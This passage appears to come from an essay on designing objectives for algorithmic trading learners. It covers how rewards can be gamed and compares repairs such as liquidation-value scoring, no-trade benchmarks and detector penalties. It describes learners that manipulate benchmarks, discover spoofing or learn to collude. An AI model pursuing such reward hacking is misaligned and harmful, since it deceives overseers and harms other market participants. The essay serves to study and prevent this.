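where v is the asset's fundamental value. In a simulator, the designer chooses v. In a real market nobody knows it, and the obvious substitutes have problems. If next month's price stands in for v, a large program can score perfectly by holding the price at $10.00 all month. An asset's actual income would be much harder to fake, but for most shares it takes years to arrive.

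An objective that rewards total welfare has to specify whose welfare counts. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman found that the traders' total surplus rose with manipulation because the losers were outside the market, so a regulator who counted only the traders' gains would have approved of it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, expect gaps like this in any reward. They compare a reward to an employment contract, which can never cover every situation. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase that appears in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Courts, custom and the worker's reputation fill the gap. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has none of these to rely on, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on institutions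 outside the reward.

A result from the economics of pay also applies here. When only part of a job can be measured, it may be better to reward that part less than you could. Paying teachers by test scores, for instance, takes time away from what the tests leave out. The same reasoning applies to a learner whose buying raises its measured return. In the position-size example with g = 6, c = 4 and k = 1, the far-sighted learner bought 3 units when 1.5 were best. If the designer gives the measured return a weight of two thirds and leaves the charge for risk unchanged, the learner buys 1.5. But the right weight depends on k. If the learner couldn't move the share's price (k = 0), the same weight would make it buy 1 unit when 1.5 were still best.

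Another idea from the paper is to "sell the firm" to the agent, which means making the reward depend on everything the owner cares about, including fines and lost customers. The firm would have to put realistic numbers on these, and someone outside the firm would still have to catch any manipulation. If a manipulation earns $202,000 and has a 1 percent chance of being caught, the fine has to reach $20.2 million to cancel the expected profit.

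### When moving the price is useful

The hardest objection to answer is that good traders move prices too, and markets depend on it. Suppose two funds each buy 20,000 shares at an average of $10.10 and lift the price from $10.00 to $10.20. One has worked out that the company's income justifies a price of $10.50, while the other knows nothing about the company's value and wants to raise the reported value of shares it already owns. Their orders that day are identical, and as Caccioli and colleagues note, whoever trades with them usually can't tell which is which.

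A penalty on impact would affect both funds, and it could even produce the same result as a cartel. In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's market, two speculators buy 167 units each when they compete and 125 each when they collude. If a regulator charged each of them an extra half of what its own impact already costs it, each would buy exactly 125. Only half of the news would then reach the price, as under full collusion, without any program having to learn anything.

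Waiting distinguishes the two funds better than measuring their price impact does. Once the company announces its results, the price goes to $10.50 and the informed fund has made $8,000. The other fund's effect on the price fades, and it has lost $2,000. Scoring against the no-trade price gives the same answer, because the announcement would have happened without the trades.

Scoring a fund at the no-trade price fails when the information would get out only through trading. The no-trade price then stays at $10.00, and the informed fund gets no credit for being right. If every fund used that score, fewer would pay for research. Waiting before scoring also fails if trend followers keep the price up long enough for a manipulator to sell, as in the pump-and-dumps and the coordinated bubbles.

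Researchers can separate the two kinds of impact on average. van der Beck and colleagues compare funds whose holdings are easy to trade with funds whose holdings aren't. If money flows in because of good news, returns should rise with inflows in both groups. Any extra rise among funds with hard-to-trade holdings probably comes from the funds' own buying pushing up prices. This price pressure explained 8 percent of the variation in returns of funds that were both large and concentrated. They suggest that every fund report its illiquidity, meaning the size of each holding relative to its daily trading volume, averaged across the portfolio. Investors could use this measure to judge which returns to distrust, but it can't show which kind of impact a single purchase had.

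I would score a fund's trading program on its actual cash plus its holdings, valued at an estimate of what the price would have been without its trades, minus the discount it would have to accept to sell those holdings. Position limits and limits on trading speed should be enforced outside the program. In the million-share example, the purchase scores about −$17,000, slightly worse than under the simple calculation because the discount grows with the holding. The price estimate is the weak point, and someone other than the program's owner should probably make it.

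### Which repair fits which failure

In simulation, Byrd tested the penalty for spoofing, and Wang and Saxena tested the freeze. The rest of this table is inferred from how each failure worked, since nobody has rerun these cases with a different objective.

| Failure | Change most likely to have helped | What it would have left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fund marks up its own million shares | Liquidation value, starting from a no-trade price | Errors in estimating that price |
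| Simulated traders move a benchmark to profit on contracts | Scoring the contracts at the no-trade benchmark, or capping them | Contracts held through another account |
| Simulated pump-and-dumps and coordinated bubbles | Crediting sales at no more than the no-trade price | Trend followers, whose reactions are hard to estimate |
| A learner discovers spoofing | A penalty from a detector | Manipulation the detector doesn't recognize |
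| The futures sale of May 2010 | A price limit and a fixed pace | A shortage of buyers for a very large sale |
| The collapse of XIV in February 2018 | A cap on the product's size relative to the futures market | Traders who buy ahead of a known order |
| Forced sales of USDe on Binance | Valuing deposits at prices from several markets | The wider fall in cryptocurrencies |
| Simulated agents all sell on a fake report | A freeze on new orders after a sharp fall | Falls caused by other sellers |
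| Simulated speculators learn to hold back | A reward for accurate prices, if anyone knows the asset's value | Most real assets, whose value nobody knows |
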